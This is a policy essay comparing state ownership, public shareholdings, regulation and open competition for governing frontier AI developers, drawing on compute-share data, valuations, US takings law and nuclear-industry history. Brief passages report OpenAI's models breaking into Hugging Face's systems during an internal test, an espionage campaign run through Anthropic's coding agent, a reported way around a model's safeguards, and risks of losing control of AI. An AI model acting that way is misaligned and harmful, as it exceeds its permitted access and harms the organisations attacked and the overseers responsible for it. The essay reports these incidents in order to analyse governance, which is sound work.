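# Governing concentrated AI capability: state ownership, regulation and open competition compared

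## What is concentrated, and what governments can change

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and very few organisations can afford to build them. A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Five companies probably each have more computing power for this work than any other developer, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the AI industry. The five are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, now part of SpaceX. All are American and privately controlled.

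Governments can respond to concentrated AI capability by owning the companies that hold it, regulating them, or relying on competitors to limit their power. What each approach can achieve depends on which stage of production is concentrated, because the stages differ in who owns them and how many companies compete.

### The production chain

Building and deploying a frontier model involves five stages. Factories make specialised chips. Cloud companies and a few developers install those chips by the hundred thousand in data centres. A developer then uses them to train a model. Over weeks or months, a program adjusts the model's parameters, a vast set of internal numbers, until the model predicts text and solves problems well. The fourth stage is the trained model itself, a file of parameters that its holder can copy for almost nothing. The fifth is deployment, when people use the model through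 a chatbot or other companies build it into their own products through an interface. Deployment also needs chips, since every answer takes computation.

Chipmaking is the most concentrated stage. Leading-edge chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes them, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). One of ASML's customers, TSMC of Taiwan, held a record 72.5 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported. These shares are only a rough guide to AI chipmaking because they include chips for phones and other goods. However, The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports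 that AI servers helped to fill TSMC's most advanced production lines to capacity. AI chips also need fast, expensive memory. Garg (2026), in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*, describes the South Korean firm SK Hynix as a key supplier of this memory, and SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of ASML's machines by the end of 2027.

Data centres have only a few more owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

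The sums are very large even for these firms. For 2026, Amazon forecasts capital spending of $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Google, Meta and Amazon had negative cash flow in that quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and Google's parent company plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares.

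Leading AI developers often train their models in data centres that other companies own. OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Rules for data-centre owners and for developers would therefore often bind different companies. By Epoch AI's tentative estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers combined used less than half. The other chips probably run smaller models, recommendation systems and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

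That share may not stay so low. Suppose the two companies start at 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. Epoch offers this as a simple illustration and doubts that chip supply could keep up.

How far other developers trail depends on the task, and the evidence is patchy. One detailed comparison, of hacking ability, dates from July 2026, when the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. *Sovereign by necessity?*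 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures compare raw capability, not what an ordinary customer could obtain. The gap is wide on the hardest tasks, but a model that no single company can withdraw can now occasionally complete an attack that only closed models could complete before.

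Investors value two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, at more than $1 trillion each. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Reported values differ because some include shares still to be issued. At the close of the first day of trading, Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion without those shares and $1.8 trillion with them, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI raised money the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

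Shareholdings also tie the stages together. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia committed $30 billion, Nairametrics reports. Alongside Anthropic's public offering, a group including Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and Google bought $26 billion of its shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google designs AI chips, rents computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it through its Gemini models. Because of these ties, counting the firms at each stage makes the industry look more divided than it is.

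### Why so few companies reach the frontier

Training a model is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before the model has any customers, and it is the same whether 10 million or 100 million people use the model. For illustration, if a model costs $5 billion to train, a developer with 100 million paying customers must recover $50 from each, while a developer with 10 million must recover $500. The larger developer can charge less or spend the difference on its next model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge are also growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

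OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter it took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A newcomer would need investors willing to bear losses on that scale for years.

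Chips and skilled staff are scarce, so money alone is not enough to compete. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. Few people know how to run the largest training projects, and Meta offered leading researchers enormous pay packages to move. Higher revenue helps a company compete for both chips and staff. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, enabling it to outbid others for chips.

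The leaders could still lose their position. In a memo leaked in 2023, a Google employee argued that no laboratory had a "moat", a lasting advantage that would keep rivals from catching up. Open-weight models spare their users the cost of training. The leaders also depend on investors' willingness to keep funding them. Nairametrics reports that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion in its autumn round, then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as doubts about AI spending spread. The figures support the narrower claim that staying at the frontier takes a continuous flow of capital that very few companies can raise, while following at some distance costs much less.

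### Four problems for policy

Concentration is not itself a harm, and people who want governments to act have different harms in mind.

The most discussed problem is harm to outsiders. A developer's mistakes can injure people who never bought its product, and a company that weighs only its own profits will spend too little on preventing damage that others bear. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI system doing most of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but organisations were targeted regardless of whether they were customers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns of larger harms, such as AI helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Several of its writers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft,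 so the paper partly reflects the views of interested parties.

Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee. The developer runs the tests, keeps the records and chooses what to publish. Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, so the developer may not know about them either. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about dangerous models work as publicity for firms that need to raise capital. A government that cannot test models itself has trouble judging whether a company's warning is honest, or whether a report that finds no danger is complete.

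Market power, the ability to raise prices or dictate terms because customers have no alternative, is the classic complaint against large firms. In AI, the evidence for it is stronger for chips than for models. Buyers of advanced chips face one dominant manufacturer and rising rental prices. Buyers of AI models can choose among several developers, and The Paypers reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models, as competition should lead it to do. That could change if OpenAI and Anthropic take up most of the world's computing power.

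The fourth problem is political power, held by both companies and governments. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that AI may shape schools, courts and national security while the executives in charge of it answer to no electorate. Governments can abuse the same technology to monitor people or control opinion. They can also restrict access to it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

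A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. A demanding safety licence may keep out careless developers, but it will also keep out some small ones, which adds to the market power of those that remain. Breaking up a dominant company gives customers more choice but may encourage racing, in which companies cut back on safety work to reach a capability before a rival. Mandatory reporting gives officials more information but does not oblige anyone to build a safer model. If the state takes over a developer, power passes from private executives to officials of a state that already has police and military powers.

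### From state ownership to open competition

The available policies differ in how many decisions the state makes itself. At one end, the state owns the developer and directs it. At the other, it enforces ordinary law and leaves decisions to companies and their customers. Regulation covers the wide range between these, where companies stay private and the law limits what they may do.

| Instrument | How it works | When it acts |
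|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The state takes over a frontier developer or runs one of its own. | Before harm |
| Public shareholding | The state or a public fund holds part of a company, sometimes as a golden share, a small stake with a veto or a board seat. | Before harm, if the shares carry control |
| Contracts and security powers | The state steers a private company as a major customer or through export and emergency laws. | Mostly before |
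| Public provision | Public money pays for models or computing power that people can use alongside private services. | Before harm, by adding an alternative |
| Licensing | A company needs an authority's permission to train or release a model, and the authority can withdraw it. | Before harm |
| Disclosure and audit | Developers report on their safety practices, and outsiders check the reports. | Before harm, with incident reports after |
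| Liability | Courts make a developer pay for harm it has caused. | After harm |
| Antitrust | Competition authorities stop mergers, punish abuses or split companies. | Both |
| Open competition | The state keeps the market open to newcomers and relies on customers to leave bad suppliers. | Mostly after |

Writers define nationalisation differently. Kalash counts subsidies, purchasing, export controls and small equity stakes as its beginning, and by that definition it has already started in several countries. The term is clearer if it is kept for the transfer of a company or its assets to the state, with or without the owners' consent. Soft nationalisation is growing state control through contracts, security powers and pressure while ownership stays private. The distinction matters because a private company under heavy state pressure still has shareholders and can go to court.

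### Acting before harm and after it

A rule that applies before harm occurs sets out what a developer must or must not do. It is the natural choice where the damage would be too great to repair, but someone has to decide in advance which activities are dangerous, and harmless projects bear the burden of compliance along with risky ones. A rule that applies after harm occurs imposes a penalty or a duty to pay damages. It requires no forecast and leaves harmless work alone, but its effect on behaviour depends on whether victims can prove the cause and whether the developer can pay. A company that could not pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it only up to the value of what it owns.

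Anderljung and colleagues want oversight during development and deployment and afterwards, with new risk assessments when users discover new abilities in a model already on sale. Risk can also arise before any customer is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, so a government inspection only at release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

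### Three tests for comparing policies

A policy passes the safety test if it lowers the chance of serious harm, above all catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. A policy that only moves dangerous work to another country or to a less careful company fails. Direct evidence is scarce because disasters are rare, so much of the case for any policy has to come from smaller incidents and other dangerous industries.

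A policy's effect on innovation depends on what useful work it delays or encourages. The number of new models is a poor measure of this, since a rule may hold back a trivial product or a valuable medical tool. Some of the delayed work may protect people. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the engineers who repair them, so restricting access hinders security work as well as commercial use.

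Accountability depends on who must answer for a decision, to whom, and who can remove them. Shareholders can replace a company's directors and voters can replace a government, but regulators are held accountable less directly and may come to serve the industry they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. Accountability is also less clear when one body combines several roles. Kalash argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority for the same company unless firm barriers separate those jobs. The foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 were in an even weaker position because they had no vote over the officials who issued the order and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, no remedy under their contracts with Anthropic, which carried it out.

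## Full state ownership of frontier AI development

A government that wants full ownership of frontier AI development could buy an existing company, found its own laboratory or merge private developers into a joint project. No national government had a publicly known frontier AI project when the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the options in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Bostrom opposes nationalising the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most mental work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AGI development might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

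With no AI case to study, the evidence has to come from law, economic theory and other industries, especially nuclear power.

### Seizing a company under American law

A US president probably could not take over an AI company without authorisation from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that has become the main guide for later courts. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress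 had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947.

The Defense Production Act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, but it does not provide for taking ownership of the company, so a takeover would need a new statute. Congress has passed such laws before. President Wilson took control of the railways in 1917 under a 1916 act, and Congress then guaranteed the owners a rent based on their past income. The railways went back to private management in 1920.

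No statute to nationalize frontier AI development is close to passing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats, who will control Congress from January 2027, want new safety rules, but that President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* interprets as early contingency planning. The Cairo Review expects an outright takeover only after a shock, such as a catastrophic cyberattack, a military crisis or the discovery that officials had missed a major advance.

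Even with a statute in place, the government would have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and courts interpret "public use" broadly. Compensation is normally the property's market value on the date of the taking, meaning the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

The government would probably still have to compensate shareholders if it called the seizure a tax. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, replied that shares are property and that the government would be taking control as well as money. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property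 by making the landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box.

### What the shares would cost

Only two of the five leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are valued separately. In November, OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, based on its offer price. Anthropic reached about $2 trillion when trading opened, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Multiplying each company's value by the share of its stock the state takes gives a rough cost.

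| Shares taken | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1.25 trillion | $1.5–2 trillion | $2.75–3.25 trillion |
| 51 per cent | $0.64 trillion | $0.77–1.02 trillion | $1.4–1.66 trillion |

The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so buying both companies outright would cost roughly two-fifths to almost half of that. If a court awarded the shareholders a 30 per cent takeover premium, the upper estimate of the price would rise to $4.2 trillion. Google, Meta and xAI would cost extra, and the government would have to value each AI business separately from its parent or buy the parent too.

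These prices are unstable. OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Talk of nationalisation could push prices down, although courts usually disregard changes in value caused by the government's own project.

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that a government could take control of Anthropic by seizing only two special shares, and that compensation for them might fall far below the company's market value. A trust holds one share, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. A company belonging to the founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share carries any claim to Anthropic's economic value. OpenAI also separates control from ownership, since a nonprofit with 26 per cent of the stock appoints the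 whole board.

Porcaro presents this as a hypothesis and expects a court might be sceptical. The ordinary shareholders would sue too, and their case would be stronger if the government closed the business than if the business kept running as before. The discount is therefore least certain when the state wants to stop sales of a dangerous model, which is when it has most reason to take over.

### Money, staff and secrecy after the purchase

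A state owner would also take on the company's spending commitments. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Customers would cover much of the computing bill if the state kept selling Claude, but taxpayers would have to cover nearly all of it if the state withdrew Claude from sale to concentrate on research or defence. OpenAI would need a subsidy even if the state kept selling its products. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew in the third quarter although its revenue rose by about half.

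Foreign customers might leave in any case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicts that nobody abroad would trust an AI company even partly owned by the US government. He compares this to American distrust of the Chinese firm Huawei (reported in Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*).

Public budgeting is poorly suited to frontier AI development because developers reserve chips and electricity years ahead. Congress usually approves money one year at a time, and federal agencies may not commit funds that it has not provided. Congress can also cancel a project partway through, as it did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Congress could approve several years of funding in advance, but it would then give up its strongest means of supervising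 the project.

Nationalising an AI laboratory would not oblige its staff to stay. Porcaro warns that engineers could leave, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, far below what private developers offer. The government could avoid that limit by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as it does at Los Alamos, where contractors' staff design nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to computing power, if it lost its best researchers or spent too much effort reporting to officials. An American laboratory would also have trouble recruiting, because many AI researchers are foreign and US security clearances generally require citizenship.

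Secrecy would also weaken supervision. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Secrecy meant to protect an AI project's methods from foreign spies could also hide its mistakes from the legislators who fund it.

### Buying, founding or merging

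A forced purchase gives the state a working organisation with trained models, computing contracts and customers. It is also the most expensive route and the most likely to drive staff away.

A government could set up a new laboratory without seizing existing companies or compensating their owners. The laboratory would have to compete for scarce chips and people, though, and catch up with companies that already have both, which could be extremely expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that if past trends continue, the largest training run possible in 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A new laboratory would also add another competitor to the race between private companies, unless the government forbade those companies to continue.

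Belfield prefers a merged project, a public-private partnership led by the United States that includes its allies. The partners would first agree on a pilot, then increase investment as they learned from it, and only later bring in the remaining frontier projects. Training would move to shared sites with strict security, and access to advanced chips would give companies and countries a reason to join. Agreements with rival states would come last. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single nation.

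Merging gradually avoids a sudden seizure and lets governments stop if the pilot fails. The partners would still have to agree on who owns the models, who may use them and who can order a halt. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades to build, so the partnership could come too late if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace.

### When a state owner has better incentives

A government can already pass safety laws for private companies, so state ownership adds something only where laws and contracts cannot specify everything that matters. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed the standard economic model of this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example.

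In the model, a manager provides a service and can make two kinds of effort that no contract covers. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* goes into improving the service and adds value *β(i)*. With effort measured in money, the net gain to society is:

*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*

Society gains most when the last unit of each effort adds a net benefit equal to its cost. This means *c′ − b′ = 1* and *β′ = 1*, where *c′* is the saving from one more unit of effort, and *b′* and *β′* are defined in the same way for the other terms.

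A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. The owner keeps the whole saving and ignores the loss of quality, so it cuts costs too far, to the point where *c′ = 1*. Improvements go beyond the contract, so the owner must persuade the government to pay extra for them. The model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, so the owner does too little work on improvements, stopping where *½β′ = 1*.

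A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government takes quality into account, so it will refuse a saving that does more harm than good. But it could replace the manager and keep part of the benefit of their ideas. If a fraction *λ* of the benefit depends on the manager staying, the manager can bargain for only half of that fraction. The conditions become *(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1* and *(λ/2)β′ = 1*. Public managers therefore cut costs too little and, whenever *λ* is below 1, innovate less than private owners.

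In a numerical example, both efforts have the same diminishing returns, with *c = 2√e* and *β = 2√i*, every dollar saved destroys *θ* dollars of quality, and *λ* is one half. The net gain is then *1.75 − 2θ* under private ownership and *0.4375 × [1 + (1 − θ)²]* under state ownership. If a saved dollar destroys 20 cents of quality, private ownership yields more, 1.35 against 0.72. If it destroys 80 cents, state ownership yields more, 0.46 against 0.15. The two are equal at about 63 cents. Where innovation matters more than in this example, cost-cutting has to do more damage before state ownership is the better choice.

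Much safety work at a frontier developer fits the model's description of quality. A company can save money by shortening a test or assigning fewer people to watch for misuse, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the remaining effort is enough. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a dollar saved could cost society more than a dollar, and no customer pays for safeguards that protect only other people. On these points the model supports state ownership, but it supports private ownership for work that customers do pay for, such as better medical or programming tools.

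The case for state ownership weakens as regulation improves. If inspectors could check how thoroughly a company tests its models, the law could forbid harmful cost-cutting while preserving the private owner's stronger incentive to innovate. The case also depends on the government's goals. In the basic model, the government values quality, but a government determined to reach a military capability before China might approve the same shortened tests as a private owner.

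### Whether public owners are safer in practice

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private operators' violations and penalties under the same US federal environmental laws. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, and controlled statistically for other differences between facilities.

Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules, and 20 per cent more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones. Regulators were also more lenient with public facilities. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the clean-air rules were 20 per cent less likely to be fined, although only 1 per cent less likely to receive a punitive sanction of any kind. Among water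 utilities that broke the rules, public ones were 3 per cent less likely to face formal enforcement.

Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations for the pattern. A public body can appeal to elected officials for relief, and taxpayers rather than shareholders pay its fines. Both explanations would apply to a state AI laboratory, and more strongly if the president wanted its work finished. Because ownership was not randomly assigned, unmeasured differences such as older equipment could account for part of the gap.

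Nuclear power gives some evidence on the opposite worry, that profit makes owners careless. From 1999, US electricity companies sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. In a 2012 study, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram associated deregulation and mergers in the industry with a 10 per cent rise in reactors' operating performance, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns.

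Most of the sellers were also private companies, but state regulators had set their prices. Hausman's study therefore tests the effect of a stronger profit motive rather than a change from government to private ownership. Her result is easy to explain because an independent producer earns nothing while its reactor is idle, and so profits from preventing faults. All the reactors also stayed under the same federal safety regulator. An AI developer, by contrast, may earn more by releasing a model early than by preventing a fault, and it has no comparable regulator.

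### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already put one powerful new technology, nuclear energy, under the control of a single public body. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories and held a monopoly on nuclear materials. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible both for promoting the industry and for licensing its reactors and protecting the public.

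The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advisers' letter. Congress responded the next year by writing the advisory committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor licences.

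A larger dispute followed in the early 1970s over emergency cooling, the system meant to keep a reactor's core from melting if the reactor loses its normal water supply. Small-scale tests had gone badly. In public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the commission's safety standards. Critics no longer believed that one agency could judge reactors fairly while encouraging companies to build them. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and from January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled licensing while a separate agency took over research and promotion.

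The split improved oversight of private reactors but left out most of the government's own weapons plants, which continued largely without an outside safety regulator. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes. The contractor that had run the plant later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. The Atomic Energy Commission never had an independent inspector with access to secret work and the power to stop it, and a government that took over an AI developer would need one.

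### One project or several

Whether the state owns AI development is a separate choice from how many projects there are, since a state could own two laboratories or give one private company a monopoly. Most proposals for nationalisation still assume a single national project, partly because merging the developers would stop them racing each other. A single project could delay a model's release to test it further without losing customers to a domestic rival. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that a single project would make safeguards easier to impose and keep dangerous models in fewer hands.

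Foreign rivals would remain, however, and a national project might alarm them. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. They give a US national project a low risk of misuse but a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of permanent authoritarian rule. They give today's lightly regulated industry a high risk of misuse and loss of control and a medium risk of the other two. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they imply that a national project would reduce the risk of misuse, increase the risks of war and authoritarian rule, and leave the risk of losing control high.

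The other main attraction of state ownership is better security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A state project could guard fewer sites and use the intelligence services' expertise. It would also attract more spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy. A government can also require private companies to meet the same security standards, so the security argument for ownership depends on whether companies could and would comply.

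The strongest objection is that one project would concentrate power in the executive branch. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed centralisation, mainly because whoever controlled the only project would face fewer checks. They were less certain about its effects on security and on competition with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, warns that state AI could be used for censorship and surveillance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*. The Volokh Conspiracy asks supporters of Sanders whether they would trust a president they opposed with the same powers.

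Advocates of nationalisation reply that private control is concentrated too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few "oligarchs" should not hold it. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who still works on AI despite putting the chance that it kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. But several companies can check one another, and a court or legislature can act against any of them without confronting the president's own project. Under state ownership, Congress could restore some separation between the developer and the president by giving control to a board with members from both parties or from allied countries, provided the board could see the work and refuse to release a model.

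A single project would also have no competitor to find its mistakes. In June 2026 Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, according to The Cairo Review. Anthropic said the problem was limited. Amazon supplies and partly owns Anthropic, but it was an outside company with its own engineers and its own reasons to report a problem. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argues more broadly that competing firms try different ideas and abandon those that fail, while a state owner has to choose in advance which technical approach to support.

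A state that owns all frontier AI development can still maintain rival teams. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos competition. Two state AI laboratories could similarly test each other's models, although both would answer to the same president and neither could easily publish what it found. They would also need separate staff and chips, both of which are scarce, and if they competed for funds they could bring back some of the racing that a single project was meant to end.

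Bostrom would instead keep AGI development in companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. Governments would still set safety rules but would promise not to expropriate the companies. Treaties, and data centres located in several countries, would make that promise harder to break. Foreign investors would have a stake in the leading project and, he hopes, less reason to race against it.

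He also argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

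The comparison works better for profits than for influence. Anthropic's public offering let a wide range of investors share in its profits, but its founders still hold a majority of the votes. Bostrom would like voting rights to be widely spread too, but his example of a suitable company includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. He also accepts that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI starts advancing very fast. In that case, he would place government representatives inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously, without taking the shareholders' property.

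## Public shareholdings and wealth funds

A government can also own part of a frontier developer and leave the rest with private investors. What it gains depends on the kind of share. An ordinary share carries a claim on income, through dividends and any rise in price, and a vote in electing directors and approving mergers. Some shares carry only one of these. Many companies issue shares with no votes, and the founders' special share in Anthropic carries votes but no income. A golden share likewise gives a state power with little or no income. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, with no vote until then.

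Existing and proposed stakes combine income and votes in very different proportions.

| Arrangement | Income for the public | Votes or vetoes for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake, 2025 | 9.9 per cent of the shares | Votes that the government must mostly cast with the board |
| US Steel golden share, 2025 | None | Veto over certain decisions, and a director |
| Chinese golden shares | About 1 per cent of a subsidiary | A director, sometimes with a veto over content |
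| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 per cent of the shares | Not settled |
| Sanders's bill | 50 per cent of the shares | Half the votes, with board seats |
| Anthropic's benefit fund | Whatever the company gives away | None |

### The stakes Washington already holds

In August 2025 the US government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel (The Business Times, *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*). It received 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion, or about $20.50 a share (Yeni Şafak, *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*). The government in effect got the shares in exchange for money it had already promised Intel, which consisted of $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme called Secure Enclave (International Business Times UK, *Trump Floats US Government Stake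 in NVIDIA*, 2026).

Intel described the holding as passive in its filing, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It kept one means of influence, a warrant for another 5 per cent that it can exercise only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. Exercising the warrant would dilute the other shareholders, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

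The investment has paid off so far. The stake peaked at $61 billion, then fell by a third within weeks to about $41 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Trump told *Fortune* that he "should have asked for more", according to a Reuters columnist.

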